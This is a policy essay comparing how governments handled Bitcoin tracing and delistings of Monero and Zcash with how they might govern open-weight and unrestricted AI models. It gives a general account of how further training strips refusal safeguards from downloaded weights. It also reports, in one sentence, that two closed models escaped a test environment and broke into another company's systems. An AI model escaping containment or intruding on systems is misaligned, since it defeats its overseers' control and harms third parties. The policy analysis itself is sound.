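# Lessons from privacy coin enforcement for governing open-weight AI models

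## What is being compared, and how to test it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A privacy coin is a cryptocurrency that hides the sender, the recipient or the amount of a payment. The technologies have little in common, but they put governments in a similar position. Each belongs to a market that the state supervises mostly through companies. AI firms run their leading models on their own servers, where they can refuse a request or close an account. Crypto exchanges deal mostly in coins such as Bitcoin, whose payments investigators can trace. People who dislike this supervision can switch to an open-weight model or a privacy coin.

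The argument to test is that regulators can leave the fringe of unrestricted AI models alone because most people use models with safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account monitoring meant to stop harmful use. Unrestricted models are open-weight models that were released without safeguards or changed so that the safeguards no longer work. Cryptocurrency seems to offer a precedent, since investigators can trace most coins and the few that hide their users still exist. The argument is a conjecture, but the cryptocurrency record can test it because states have tried several different measures against privacy tools and enough time has passed to see what happened.

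Few people have written the conjecture down. The nearest thing to a full statement is Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would leave some time to prepare if the open ones turned out to be dangerous. He also expects governments to do little before a harm and a great deal after it. In his scenario, criminals will hack companies with open models, the damage will reach billions of dollars, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI." He favors waiting, since he doubts that open weights can last and declines to spend political effort on a ban now. His case rests on a lead in capability, whereas the conjecture rests on a share of users, and an unrestricted model with few users could still be very good. He concedes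 that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that no small attack may come early enough to serve as a warning.

A corporate version of the idea is older. According to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Meta had reached an "unspoken consensus" to release open models behind the frontier and keep their best ones closed. OpenAI approved its open model gpt-oss partly because its closed GPT-5, released two days later, was better. The commentary criticizes this consensus, arguing that it would leave everyone dependent on a handful of firms.

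In *America Should Out-Open China*, Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) explicitly make the comparison, but for the opposite purpose. They write for Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group in Washington, and see open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as parts of one fight over whether lawful technology may exist without a point at which government can intervene. Their example is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US plan for encryption with a spare key held by officials. They say criminals were never going to choose the version that police could open.

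This is a problem for the conjecture. Safeguards on the mainstream cover only people willing to use it. If those who mean harm move to the fringe, the mainstream could have 99 percent of all users but a much smaller share of the dangerous ones.

### How coins show or hide payments

Bitcoin records every payment in a shared ledger that anyone can read. The ledger lists addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names. Each payment spends coins from an earlier payment, so the entries form chains. Goodell and Aste (2018) explain in *Can Cryptocurrencies Preserve Privacy and Comply with Regulations?* that an observer who follows these links can eventually work out who the users are. Analysts group addresses that probably have one owner, then look for a single link between the group and a known person, such as a withdrawal from an exchange that checked its customer's identity. Goodell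 and Aste cite an argument that this makes Bitcoin less private than an ordinary bank payment.

A user of a traceable coin can try to avoid being traced by using a mixer, a service or program that pools many users' coins so that no visible link connects a deposit with a withdrawal. Tornado Cash does this with self-executing programs on public blockchains, according to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025). But people who use mixers stand out from those who don't, so *SoK* (2025), a survey of mixing methods, rates privacy as strongest where it is part of everyday payments.

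Monero takes that route and hides every payment by default, using three techniques. A ring signature proves that one member of a group signed a payment without revealing which member. Stealth addresses give each payment a fresh destination, so an outsider cannot tell which payments went to the same person. Confidential transactions hide the amount but still let the network check that nobody has created coins out of nothing. These protections are imperfect, and Riccardo Spagni, then a spokesman for the project, called privacy "a constant cat-and-mouse battle". Researchers found, for example, that Monero picked the other members of a ring signature's group unevenly, which helped an observer guess the real signer.

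Zcash users can choose whether to make their payments private. Payments between transparent addresses are as visible as Bitcoin's, while payments between shielded addresses are not. The same coin can therefore be mainstream or fringe depending on how a person uses it, but some exchanges still dropped Zcash along with Monero.

### What model weights are, and why safeguards come off

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that "encode what a trained model has learned" (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). They are one part of a larger system. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma list eight components, including computing hardware, training data, source code and human labour, and note that a developer can open some while closing others. The weights matter most to a regulator because training is the expensive step, and someone who has the weights and enough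 hardware can run the model without anyone's permission.

With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model file. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open model but cannot disable the copies already made.

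A user can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights because the filters are separate programs that the user need not run, and refusal training only adjusts parameters that further training can adjust again. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome. A more durable defence, which some developers use, is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This has worked for whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but poorly for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt on gpt-oss had no effect.

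The fringe is already sizeable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study, drew on 8,608 repositories of models with altered safety training. Those repositories are places to download models, so their number is a poor guide to how many people use them. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but had become far more accessible and popular in recent months.

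"Open-weight" and "unrestricted" are therefore different categories, and the conjecture is about unrestricted models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model behind its own filters and logs is part of the mainstream, while a person who downloads the same model and removes its safeguards at home is part of the fringe. Both use the same release, so a government that wants to act on the fringe must either act on the release, which also affects the hospital, or find the people who remove the safeguards.

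### Four explanations

Four explanations could plausibly account for why a state restricts one fringe product and leaves another alone. Each leads to different expectations about what officials say, when they act and how far their rules extend.

The conjecture, called the tolerance explanation, is that states leave the fringe alone because the mainstream covers enough users. If that is right, officials should mention the mainstream's coverage when they defend an exemption, and should act when the fringe grows or catches up. In its 2024 report on open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA at least used closed models as a forecast, calling their abilities good indicators of what open ones would later do. The timing of a more recent episode fits the explanation. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model within a generation of the American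 frontier by independent measures. Eight days later, US officials told AI companies that they were considering extending their model reviews to open-weight models, which were then exempt, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). This is weak support, because officials were only considering the change. They also had a separate reason to tighten oversight generally, since in the same weeks OpenAI disclosed that two of its closed models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

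Some Monero users expect growth to have the reverse effect. One advocate told the cryptocurrency news site DL News (*How Bitcoin's rise made Monero a darknet 'boogeyman' for regulators*) that regulators would find a crackdown much harder if Monero spread as Bitcoin had after 2017. If rules became gentler after a fringe grew, that would count against the tolerance explanation.

Under the substitution explanation, a strong mainstream has the opposite effect. States restrict the fringe because lawful users can turn to the mainstream instead, so the strictest rules should appear where the substitutes are best. Goodell and Aste described something similar in 2018, writing that Japanese and American authorities had moved against privacy coins "whilst accepting other cryptocurrencies as legitimate by comparison". They call these moves bans, although the measure they describe in Japan is pressure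 on exchanges. Spagni, by then Monero's former lead maintainer, complained to DL News that as Bitcoin won acceptance, regulators needed a new "boogeyman". He has an obvious interest in casting Monero as a scapegoat, but his claim can be checked against dates. If rules on privacy coins hardened as Bitcoin became respectable, that would support substitution over tolerance.

The reach explanation, which is less flattering to the state, is that the fringe survives because officials cannot get at it. If so, their rules should stop at intermediaries, the businesses that users pass through and the state can regulate, such as an exchange, a payment company or a model-hosting site. What people do on their own machines should not change. In the AI debate, this idea usually appears as an argument against trying to regulate. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight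 Models*, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread worldwide in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy disagrees because most people get weights from a hosting site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He argues that a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would not follow. He sees the real limit as foreign companies beyond American jurisdiction.

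Both of them could be right about different people, since a ban on hosting would stop casual users but hardly slow determined ones. MacCarthy's point is still a useful test of the reach explanation, because if officials could easily act against an obvious intermediary but don't, inability cannot fully explain their restraint. An executive at Cake, which makes a Monero wallet, told DL News that officials might also stop short of a ban because outlawing the coin would advertise it.

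The final explanation is interest, meaning that states leave the fringe alone because they value what it offers. If so, exemptions should follow national advantage. Industry argues in these terms. In a 2026 letter that more than 150 companies signed, Microsoft (2026) and others admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but opposed prohibition and tied open models to "American sovereignty and prosperity". Tech Brew guessed that the White House had left open-weight models out of its review because it wanted more American ones. In China, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

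The clearest way to test whether national interest explains an exemption is to check whether it also covers a rival's products. MacCarthy reads the American exemption as covering Chinese open models, which would be hard to explain by national advantage alone. But this reading is an inference, since the administration has not published the framework.

A single rule often fits two explanations equally well. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the rule, points out that the controls did not apply to published weights. Officials may have seen no sense in licensing the export of a file that anyone abroad could download, or they may have wanted to spare American developers of open models. The text of the rule fits both motives, and the Trump administration moved to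 rescind it that May, before anyone could see how it worked in practice. Comparing cases and looking at the order of events therefore gives better evidence.

### A decision rule

Some arithmetic helps to show how the explanations relate. It is an illustration only, and the numbers are invented. Let H be the harm that the fringe does and e the share of that harm that a restriction would remove. Let C be the cost of enforcement. Let V be the fringe's value to lawful users and s the share of that value that the mainstream can replace. Restriction pays when

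e × H > C + V × (1 − s)

The left side is the harm removed, and the right side is the cost of enforcement plus whatever lawful users lose and cannot find elsewhere. The values are e = 0.3, C = 10 and V = 50 throughout.

| Mainstream | H | s | Harm removed | Total cost | Does restriction pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces half the fringe's value | 100 | 0.5 | 30 | 35 | No |
| Replaces nine tenths of it | 100 | 0.9 | 30 | 15 | Yes |
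| Replaces nine tenths and also reduces the harm | 40 | 0.9 | 12 | 15 | No |

Good mainstream options therefore both strengthen and weaken the case for restriction. They reduce the burden that a restriction places on lawful users, but they may also leave less harm for it to remove. With H at 100, restriction becomes worthwhile once s exceeds 0.6, but with H at 40, s must exceed 0.96.

Each explanation is a claim about the size of one of these variables. The tolerance explanation is that H is small, the substitution explanation is that s is large, and the reach explanation is that e is small or C is large. The interest explanation is that V is large, if V includes the government's own advantage as well as the value to lawful users. Tolerance and substitution therefore differ on who moves to the mainstream when it improves. If harmful users move along with everyone else, H falls and tolerance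 looks sensible. If only lawful users move, as the Clipper Chip argument implies, H stays the same while s rises, and the case for restriction gets stronger.

The letters also depend on each other. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative drives people to offshore providers and private machines, where nobody can audit them, while restriction with a good alternative, such as monitored cloud services at subsidised prices, keeps more of them in view. Moving to another tool or channel is called displacement, and it lowers e, so a better mainstream may raise e as well as s. If e is 0.4 in the last row of the table, the harm removed is 16 against a cost of 15, and the answer becomes yes again. Gomes's evidence is indirect, however. It includes a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 percent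 of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden chatbots, but neither involves a government restricting weights.

An average value of s can mislead too. An s of 0.9 might mean that every lawful user loses a tenth of the benefit, or that one in ten loses all of it. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes people who lose all of it. A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude sends the plan to a company that answers government requests for data, and may need a bank card to use the service. A better closed model would not solve this. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the assistants that activists need, so part of V is still in the future. Other tools have hardly any lawful use, so their V is close to zero and the cost of enforcement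 is the only reason not to restrict them. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts restrictions on such technology, and mentions prosecutions of mixer operators in the same passage.

The rule treats H, the fringe's harm, as known. But the AI harms that worry people most are rare and very large, so a year without one is weak evidence that H is small. Waiting for better evidence also lowers e, because every copy of a model downloaded in the meantime stays in circulation.

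### What counts as having worked

People on opposite sides of these disputes often cite different results of the same measure. This section separates five of those results: access, total use, criminal use, the burden on lawful users, and whether the measure survives in court.

Access is how easily an ordinary person can get the coin or the model, and total use is how much people use it. One can change without the other. After several large exchanges stopped trading Monero in some or all countries, DL News found that buyers could still purchase Bitcoin and swap it for Monero inside a wallet such as Cake. It also found that at one gift-card shop, the value of Monero purchases had overtaken Bitcoin's for the first time. This is weak evidence of total use, because it covers one shop and the report relied largely on Monero enthusiasts. Still, a regulator who counted only exchanges would have judged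 enforcement a success, even though Monero payments might not have fallen.

Criminal use is the most important measure for H and the hardest to observe. Privacy coins hide the payments an analyst would want to count, and when a model runs on someone's own computer, nobody else has a log of its use. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as the coins that illegal markets accept, the files that police seize, and arrests. Arrests are ambiguous because they can show both that criminals used a coin and that investigators could sometimes catch them anyway, as when Japanese police arrested 18 people for laundering money through Monero.

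A rule's burden on lawful users is V × (1 − s). It rarely appears in official accounts because the people who bear it seldom report it. They include customers who give up on a coin, researchers who never download a model, and programmers who drop a project for fear of prosecution.

Survival in court is a separate criterion, since a judge can annul a measure that meets all the others. The timing of the ruling also matters, because a rule struck down after three years of litigation may already have driven away the users and developers it targeted, and they may not return once it is gone.

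## Bitcoin: how a traceable currency was regulated

Bitcoin has no company behind it that a government could license or fine. Volunteers maintain the software, and computers around the world keep copies of the ledger. Governments supervise it through the businesses where people exchange bitcoins for ordinary money, and have hardly regulated the software itself.

### Regulating the businesses around the software

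The United States set the pattern for regulating Bitcoin in March 2013, when the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the rules against money laundering, issued guidance on virtual currencies. The guidance divided the people who deal in them into users, exchangers and administrators (FinCEN, 2013). A user obtains the currency to buy goods or services and has no obligations to FinCEN. An exchanger trades it for other money as a business, and an administrator issues a currency and can withdraw it from circulation. FinCEN classed exchangers and administrators as money transmitters, so they must register, keep records and report suspicious payments.

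Since Bitcoin has no administrator, the duties fell on exchangers. They could also fall on miners, who earn new bitcoins by doing the computation that secures the ledger. A miner who spends those coins on goods is a user, but one who sells them for dollars is a money transmitter. FinCEN treated bitcoins like dollars because its definition of money transmission already covered any value that substitutes for currency, and its argument did not rely on traceability.

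FinCEN's May 2019 guidance applied the same approach to newer businesses, and regulation came to depend largely on who controls the coins. A company that holds customers' coins and sends them on request is a money transmitter, but someone who keeps their own coins in a wallet program is not, and neither is the program's supplier. A mixer that takes custody of coins must also register, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026). Congress made a similar distinction in the GENIUS Act of 2025, a law on stablecoins, coins designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Its definition of a service provider excludes people who develop ledger software or programs for holding one's own coins.

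Registered exchanges have to check who their customers are. Goodell and Aste observed that most users of popular coins opened accounts with companies, although nobody needs an account to own bitcoins, and that many were speculators who might not care about identity checks. Without those accounts, the checks could have missed most Bitcoin users. FinCEN also punished exchanges that ignored the rules. It took actions of $100 million against BitMEX and $29 million against Bittrex, and its settlement with Binance was the largest in the Treasury's history. In some of these cases, it faulted the company for failing to use tracing software.

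The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, extended this approach to other countries in 2018 and 2019. Its "travel rule" requires an exchange to collect the names of the sender and recipient and pass them to the business that receives the payment. If a customer of one exchange pays a customer of another, the public ledger lists their addresses and both exchanges have their names. The American version applies to transfers of $3,000 or more.

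Governments have adopted travel rule laws faster than they have enforced them. FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions surveyed had passed such laws, up from 85 of 117 a year earlier, but 55 of the 91 had yet to issue a finding or take any action under them. Governments reported these figures themselves, and the 109 exclude countries that ban cryptocurrency businesses or did not reply. The 91 jurisdictions make up 44 percent of the 205 members of FATF's network.

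### How investigators trace a payment

Investigators start a trace from an address they can already connect to a crime, such as the one in a ransom demand. Its owner probably controls other addresses, which investigators then try to group with it. If a single payment draws on coins at several addresses, one person probably holds the keys to all of them, because the payment needs a signature for each. Change can also link addresses. A Bitcoin payment spends the full amount of an earlier receipt, so someone who received 10 bitcoins and wants to pay 3 sends the other 7 back to themselves, less a fee, often at a new address. An analyst who can tell the change from the payment adds the new address to the group.

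The analyst then follows the coins forward. Launderers often use what the Treasury calls a peel chain. A thief with 100 bitcoins might send 2 to an exchange and 98 to a fresh address, then 2 more to the exchange and 96 to another address, and so on. Each deposit looks small and comes from a different address. On the ledger, however, the deposits all branch off one line of shrinking balances, a pattern that software can detect.

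At this point, investigators have addresses but no names. Tracing companies keep lists of addresses that belong to exchanges, and when the coins reach one of these addresses, investigators can serve the exchange with a subpoena or a warrant. In one U.S. Department of Justice affidavit, an investigator asked for a warrant to seize everything in a Binance account identified by user number, email address and name. Without the exchanges' identity checks, the trace would often lead to an account whose owner the exchange could not name.

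The ledger is also permanent, so a trace can begin long after the crime. The FBI shut down Silk Road, an online drug market, in 2013. Investigators found 51,351 bitcoins from the site only later, and an Internal Revenue Service agent applied to forfeit them in a U.S. Department of Justice filing.

Grouping addresses by owner relies on probabilities, and some mixers exploit this by having strangers make a joint payment so that they look like a single owner. Launderers also swap coins for others on a different blockchain, and each swap makes the analyst's conclusion less certain. Companies told the Treasury that tracing tools miss some addresses and blockchains, and that some firms buy several tools to check one against another. They also said there is no standard way to present the evidence, so some firms save screenshots.

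### The Colonial Pipeline ransom

On May 7, 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which delivered an estimated 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, to shut down part of its system. The company paid about 75 bitcoins to DarkSide, the group behind the ransomware, and told the FBI. The payment was worth $4.4 million, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021). The government seized most of the payment a month later.

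The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency* describes how investigators followed the ransom through several transfers on the public ledger and found that about 63.7 bitcoins had reached one address. The FBI had the private key to that address, which works like a password and lets its holder move the coins. A judge approved the seizure on June 7. The department did not explain how the FBI had obtained the key.

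The government recovered 85 percent of the bitcoins but only 52 percent of their original dollar value, because the price had fallen from about $59,000 per coin to about $36,000. DarkSide leased its software to affiliates who carried out the attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the tracing company Elliptic believed the affiliate's cut was 85 percent and the developers' was 15 percent. The FBI therefore probably recovered the attacker's share but not the developers'.

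The FBI used the ledger to find the money and the key to take it. The department's account includes no legal demand on an exchange, and the FBI did not need to know who owned the address. The case is therefore good evidence that investigators can follow bitcoins, but weaker evidence that they can always recover them, since they seldom have the key. If Colonial had paid in Monero, investigators would have had no visible trail to follow on the ledger.

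### Did officials accept Bitcoin because they could trace it?

Some officials have welcomed criminals' use of Bitcoin. Lilita Infante, a special agent at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, said in an interview published by the Los Angeles Times (August 7, 2018) that the blockchain gave agents many tools for identifying people, and added, "I actually want them to keep using them." After the Colonial seizure, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said on June 7, 2021 that the old adage "follow the money" still applied (*DAG Monaco Delivers Remarks at Press Conference on Darkside Attack*).

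These remarks show that investigators liked the ledger, but not that the government allowed Bitcoin because of it. Infante was an agent describing her own work and Monaco was announcing a success, both years after FinCEN had settled how to treat exchanges. Infante's figures also make it hard to argue that officials accepted Bitcoin because its users were mostly harmless. She estimated that crime was behind about 90 percent of transactions when she first encountered Bitcoin in her cases, around 2013, and about 10 percent by 2018. If she was right, FinCEN chose to regulate exchanges when most Bitcoin activity was criminal.

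In February 2014 Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia wrote to US regulators asking them to ban Bitcoin, partly because its anonymity attracted criminals. They declined, but other governments went further. China restricted exchanges to stop money leaving the country, as Goodell and Aste note, and in September 2021 declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. In 2026 FATF counted 33 jurisdictions with bans, 21 of them total and the rest partial. That was 23 percent of the jurisdictions that answered, up from 11 percent in 2023. Partial bans often forbid people to pay with cryptocurrency but let them trade it, which suggests that governments were more concerned with protecting their own currencies than with traceability.

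Bans have been difficult to enforce. Sixteen of the 21 jurisdictions with total bans told FATF that they had acted against illegal operators. FATF still considers enforcement uneven and worries that more countries will adopt bans they cannot carry out.

### How much of the activity is criminal

Most estimates of crime's share of cryptocurrency transactions come from companies that sell tracing services. Chainalysis, one of the largest, estimated in January 2026 that criminal addresses had received at least $154 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of the volume it could attribute. It estimated that stablecoins made up 84 percent of the criminal total. Such a company has reasons both to overstate and to understate crime, because its government customers buy tracing to find crime and its exchange customers benefit if the industry looks mostly legitimate.

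The method also has a built-in bias. A tracing company counts only money that reaches addresses it has already linked to crime, so it misses payments to a dealer's unknown address. Its figure for criminal money is therefore a minimum, which rises as it identifies more addresses. The total volume includes a great deal of trading that has little to do with payments. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group that wants stricter rules, cautions that the figures in its own report on cryptocurrency crime are "directional rather than definitive".

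Official figures avoid the commercial interest, but they cover only losses and payments that people chose or were required to report, and they don't measure crime's share of all activity. In 2024, victims reported more than $9 billion in cryptocurrency fraud losses to the FBI, including $5.8 billion from investment schemes. Ransomware payments reported to FinCEN fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to about $734 million in 2024.

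A falling share can also hide growing harm. Infante said that the criminal volume had "grown tremendously" even as its share fell from 90 percent to 10. For both to be true, total activity must have grown more than ninefold. The harm in the decision rule, H, is an amount, so a small percentage of a huge market does not show that H is small.

Criminals' move to stablecoins matters more for the conjecture. FATF (2026) announced in July that most identified criminal activity on blockchains now involves stablecoins. Criminals use them even though many issuers can freeze their coins, which nobody can do to a bitcoin. One issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group that had laundered at least $4 billion. The group then launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

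Some criminals kept using the supervised products, although the Clipper Chip argument would predict that they would all leave. One reason, Infante said in 2018, was that Monero and Zcash were too thinly traded for large sums. She also said that criminals still overwhelmingly used Bitcoin. But the data are biased toward this conclusion, because investigators can identify crime more easily in coins they can trace. Some criminals also leave once supervision costs them money, as the Cambodian group did.

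### What the case supports

Bitcoin is mainstream, so its acceptance cannot show that states tolerate a fringe. Payments between wallets that people hold themselves are a better test, because states do not supervise them. No business handles these payments, so the travel rule does not apply. Of the 66 jurisdictions that gave FATF a risk rating for them, 58 called the risk high, so governments probably did not leave them alone because they thought them harmless. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect data on how large the activity is, so most could hardly know whether the mainstream covers enough users.

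Limited regulatory reach explains this better than tolerance does. FATF similarly leaves financial services that run entirely as software, with nobody in control, outside its standards because the standards "cannot be readily applied to them". It still considers these services a significant risk. In the same report, it warns that criminals may run open-weight models on their own hardware to avoid the safeguards of commercial AI services, though it cites no case.

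Governments' ability to reach exchanges does not explain why most of them license exchanges instead of closing them. Interest in the industry explains some of this, at least in Washington, where the Treasury now describes its aim as "restoring U.S. leadership in digital asset technologies". There is also some support for the idea that Bitcoin serves as a lawful substitute for privacy coins. FATF reports that many governments license cryptocurrency businesses while placing extra restrictions on privacy coins and other anonymity services. Those restrictions are easier to defend when people can lawfully buy a traceable coin, but this pattern alone does not show that governments imposed them for that reason.

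## Monero and Zcash: removal from exchanges

Governments have mostly put pressure on exchanges rather than on the owners of privacy coins. Since 2018 many large exchanges have delisted Monero, which hides every payment, and some have also delisted Zcash, which hides a payment only if the user chooses. An exchange that delists a coin closes its markets in that coin, stops taking deposits and sets a deadline for customers to withdraw their holdings. The coin's network keeps running and owners can still spend the coin, but they lose the easiest place to exchange it for dollars or bitcoins, and newcomers lose the easiest place to buy it.

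### Laws, pressure and caution

Only some of the delistings resulted from a law. Most entries in the table come from *Monero's Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (Kopyciok, Victor and Schmid, 2025) and Coinspeaker's *Monero (XMR), ZCash (ZEC) and Other Privacy Coins Face Highest Delisting*, which relies on the tracing company Chainalysis and the data company Kaiko.

| Date | Who acted | What happened | Basis |
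|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Japan | Exchanges stopped trading privacy coins | Regulators |
| 2019 | OKX Korea, Upbit | Dropped Monero | FATF guidelines |
| 2020 | South Korea, Australia | Regulators pressed exchanges to drop privacy coins | Regulators |
| 2021–2022 | Bittrex, then Huobi | Dropped Monero | Companies' concerns about transparency |
| 2023 | Dubai (United Arab Emirates) | New crypto rules banned privacy coins | Law |
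| January 2024 | OKX | Dropped Monero, Zcash and Dash | Company's listing criteria |
| February 2024 | Binance | Dropped Monero | Company's listing standards |
| End of 2024 | Kraken | Dropped Monero in the European Economic Area | Company, as EU law took effect |
| November 2026 | MEXC, then KuCoin | Ended ordinary trading in Monero | Companies |

Even the government entries are not all bans. Chainalysis describes Japan's measure as a ban on trading, whereas Goodell and Aste described it in 2018 as pressure on exchanges. In South Korea, the exchanges acted a year before the regulators. The exchanges had reason to worry about FATF's standards, including the travel rule on sharing customers' names. An exchange can record the sender of a Monero payment as easily as the sender of a Bitcoin payment, but it cannot check Monero's ledger to see whether the coins were stolen.

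Exchanges' notices rarely make clear whether they removed a coin because of the law or out of caution. When OKX dropped three privacy coins, it announced the removal of 20 trading pairs, several of them in ordinary coins, and explained only that they did not meet its listing criteria, according to The Block's *OKX to delist slew of altcoins* (2023). Binance's notice of February 6, 2024 was just as vague, citing "the high level of standard we expect" and the possibility that "the industry changes", according to The Block's *Binance to delist Monero after previously adding 'monitoring tag;' XMR drops 15%* (2024). The same notice covered Aragon, Multichain and Vai, none of which is a privacy coin.

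Where an exchange delists a coin is better evidence of its reasons. Kraken removed Monero in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) at the end of 2024, when MiCA, the EU's licensing law for crypto companies, came fully into force. Under MiCA, exchanges cannot deal in privacy coins unless the holders can be identified, according to Blockworks' *Empire Newsletter*. Kraken kept its Monero market elsewhere, so the law is very probably the reason.

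In May 2023, Binance planned to restrict 12 privacy coins for customers in France, Italy, Poland and Spain. Blockworks' *Binance backtracks on delisting privacy coins in some EU nations* reports that it then reconsidered in light of EU requirements. The reversal spared seven coins, including Zcash and Dash, but not Monero, according to crypto.news' *Major CEXs persist in delisting anonymous coins*. These decisions appear to be responses to European law, but in February 2024 Binance dropped Monero altogether, including in places with no rule against it.

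DL News attributed the delisting to Binance's guilty plea. In November 2023, Binance admitted violating US banking law and agreed to pay more than $4 billion and strengthen its controls against money laundering. Nobody needed to mention Monero, because a company that has just agreed to pay that much for weak checks has little reason to keep a coin it cannot check, especially a small one. Monero and Zcash together were worth $3.48 billion at the time, less than a quarter of what customers traded on Binance in a single day. The legal news site Mondaq presents the delisting as an early effect of the EU's later ban on privacy coins. That is possible, since lawmakers were already discussing a ban, but they adopted it almost four months after Binance's notice.

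KuCoin's reasons are the least clear. *Monero's Delisting Nightmare Continues* (Belov, 2026) reports that the exchange's notice of November 26, 2026 cited platform policies and no specific legal requirement. KuCoin (2025) announced that its European company had won an Austrian licence to serve 29 countries, and the EU ban will apply to that company from July 2027. The ban would explain a European delisting like Kraken's, but KuCoin closed all its Monero markets. It may have found one worldwide policy cheaper than separate regional ones, or expected other countries to copy the EU.

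Most of these decisions fall somewhere between a ban and a free choice. Governments made Monero risky to handle, and exchanges responded by removing it. A model-hosting site may similarly remove an AI model that no law forbids.

### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), an anti-money-laundering law that applies from July 10, 2027, contains the broadest legal ban so far. Article 79 prohibits banks, other financial institutions and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts, or any account that lets customers conceal their identity or makes transactions anonymous or harder to follow, "including through anonymity-enhancing coins".

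Article 2 defines these coins as crypto-assets with built-in features designed to make information about transfers anonymous, "either systematically or optionally". The definition appears to cover both Monero, where these features always apply, and Zcash, where they are optional.

An exchange that wanted to keep Zcash could still argue that its accounts are allowed, because the definition is about coins and the prohibition is about accounts. If the exchange accepted and paid out Zcash only through transparent addresses, whose payments anyone can see, its lawyer could say that the account gives customers no way to hide anything. A supervisor could reply that customers can withdraw their coins to their own transparent address and hide them a minute later, and that the article expressly names the coins. The supervisor seems to have the stronger argument, since lawmakers specifically included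 optional features.

People may still own privacy coins. Article 79 applies only to companies that keep accounts, so it does not stop someone from holding Monero in a wallet program on their own computer, or a friend or shop from accepting it. Recital 160, in the law's explanatory preamble, also excludes suppliers of wallet hardware and software that cannot access or control the coins.

The regulation allows a good deal of anonymous payment in cash. Under Article 80, a business may accept cash payments of up to €10,000 for goods or services, and cash payments between private individuals have no limit. At an exchange, however, even a €20 balance in Monero would be unlawful. Article 80 does not limit Monero payments outside exchanges, because it covers only cash.

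### What happened to the price

*Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins* (Renwick and Gleasure, 2026) examines how Binance's delisting affected Monero's price. Nobody can observe what Monero would have cost if Binance had kept it, so Renwick and Gleasure used the synthetic control method to estimate that price. In this method, researchers choose a weighted mix of other assets whose price moved like that of the asset being studied before the event, then measure how far the two diverge afterwards.

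In an invented example, a mix of 60 percent coin A and 40 percent coin B follows Monero closely until February 2024. The mix then rises by 10 percent while Monero falls by 20 percent. From a starting value of 100, Monero is at 80 when the mix implies 110, so the estimated effect of the delisting is a loss of about 27 percent.

Renwick and Gleasure found a significant negative effect, with no immediate recovery. Press reports from the time give only the raw fall in price, which is a different quantity. According to CryptoSlate's *Monero rebounds with 23% gain, marking recovery from news of Binance delisting*, the price fell from above $160 to $100, or about 37 percent, in roughly 12 hours and partly rebounded the next day. CoinDesk (2024) gives a low of $114.26. Prices differ between exchanges, and they differ more during a panic.

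One weakness of the method here is that it covers only one event and one coin, so any other bad news for Monero in the same weeks would count as an effect of the delisting. OKX had dropped Monero a month earlier, and Binance had already marked it with a warning tag, so some of the damage probably came before the announcement. The delisting may also hurt the comparison coins. On the day of KuCoin's notice in 2026, when Monero fell 15 percent in less than five hours, EconoTimes' *Four Monero Spot Pairs Face KuCoin Delisting on Nov. 30* (2026) carried a headline about Zcash losing more than 12 percent in 24 hours. The whole market may have been falling, or investors may have feared that Zcash would be next. In the second case, a mix containing Zcash would make the effect on Monero look too small.

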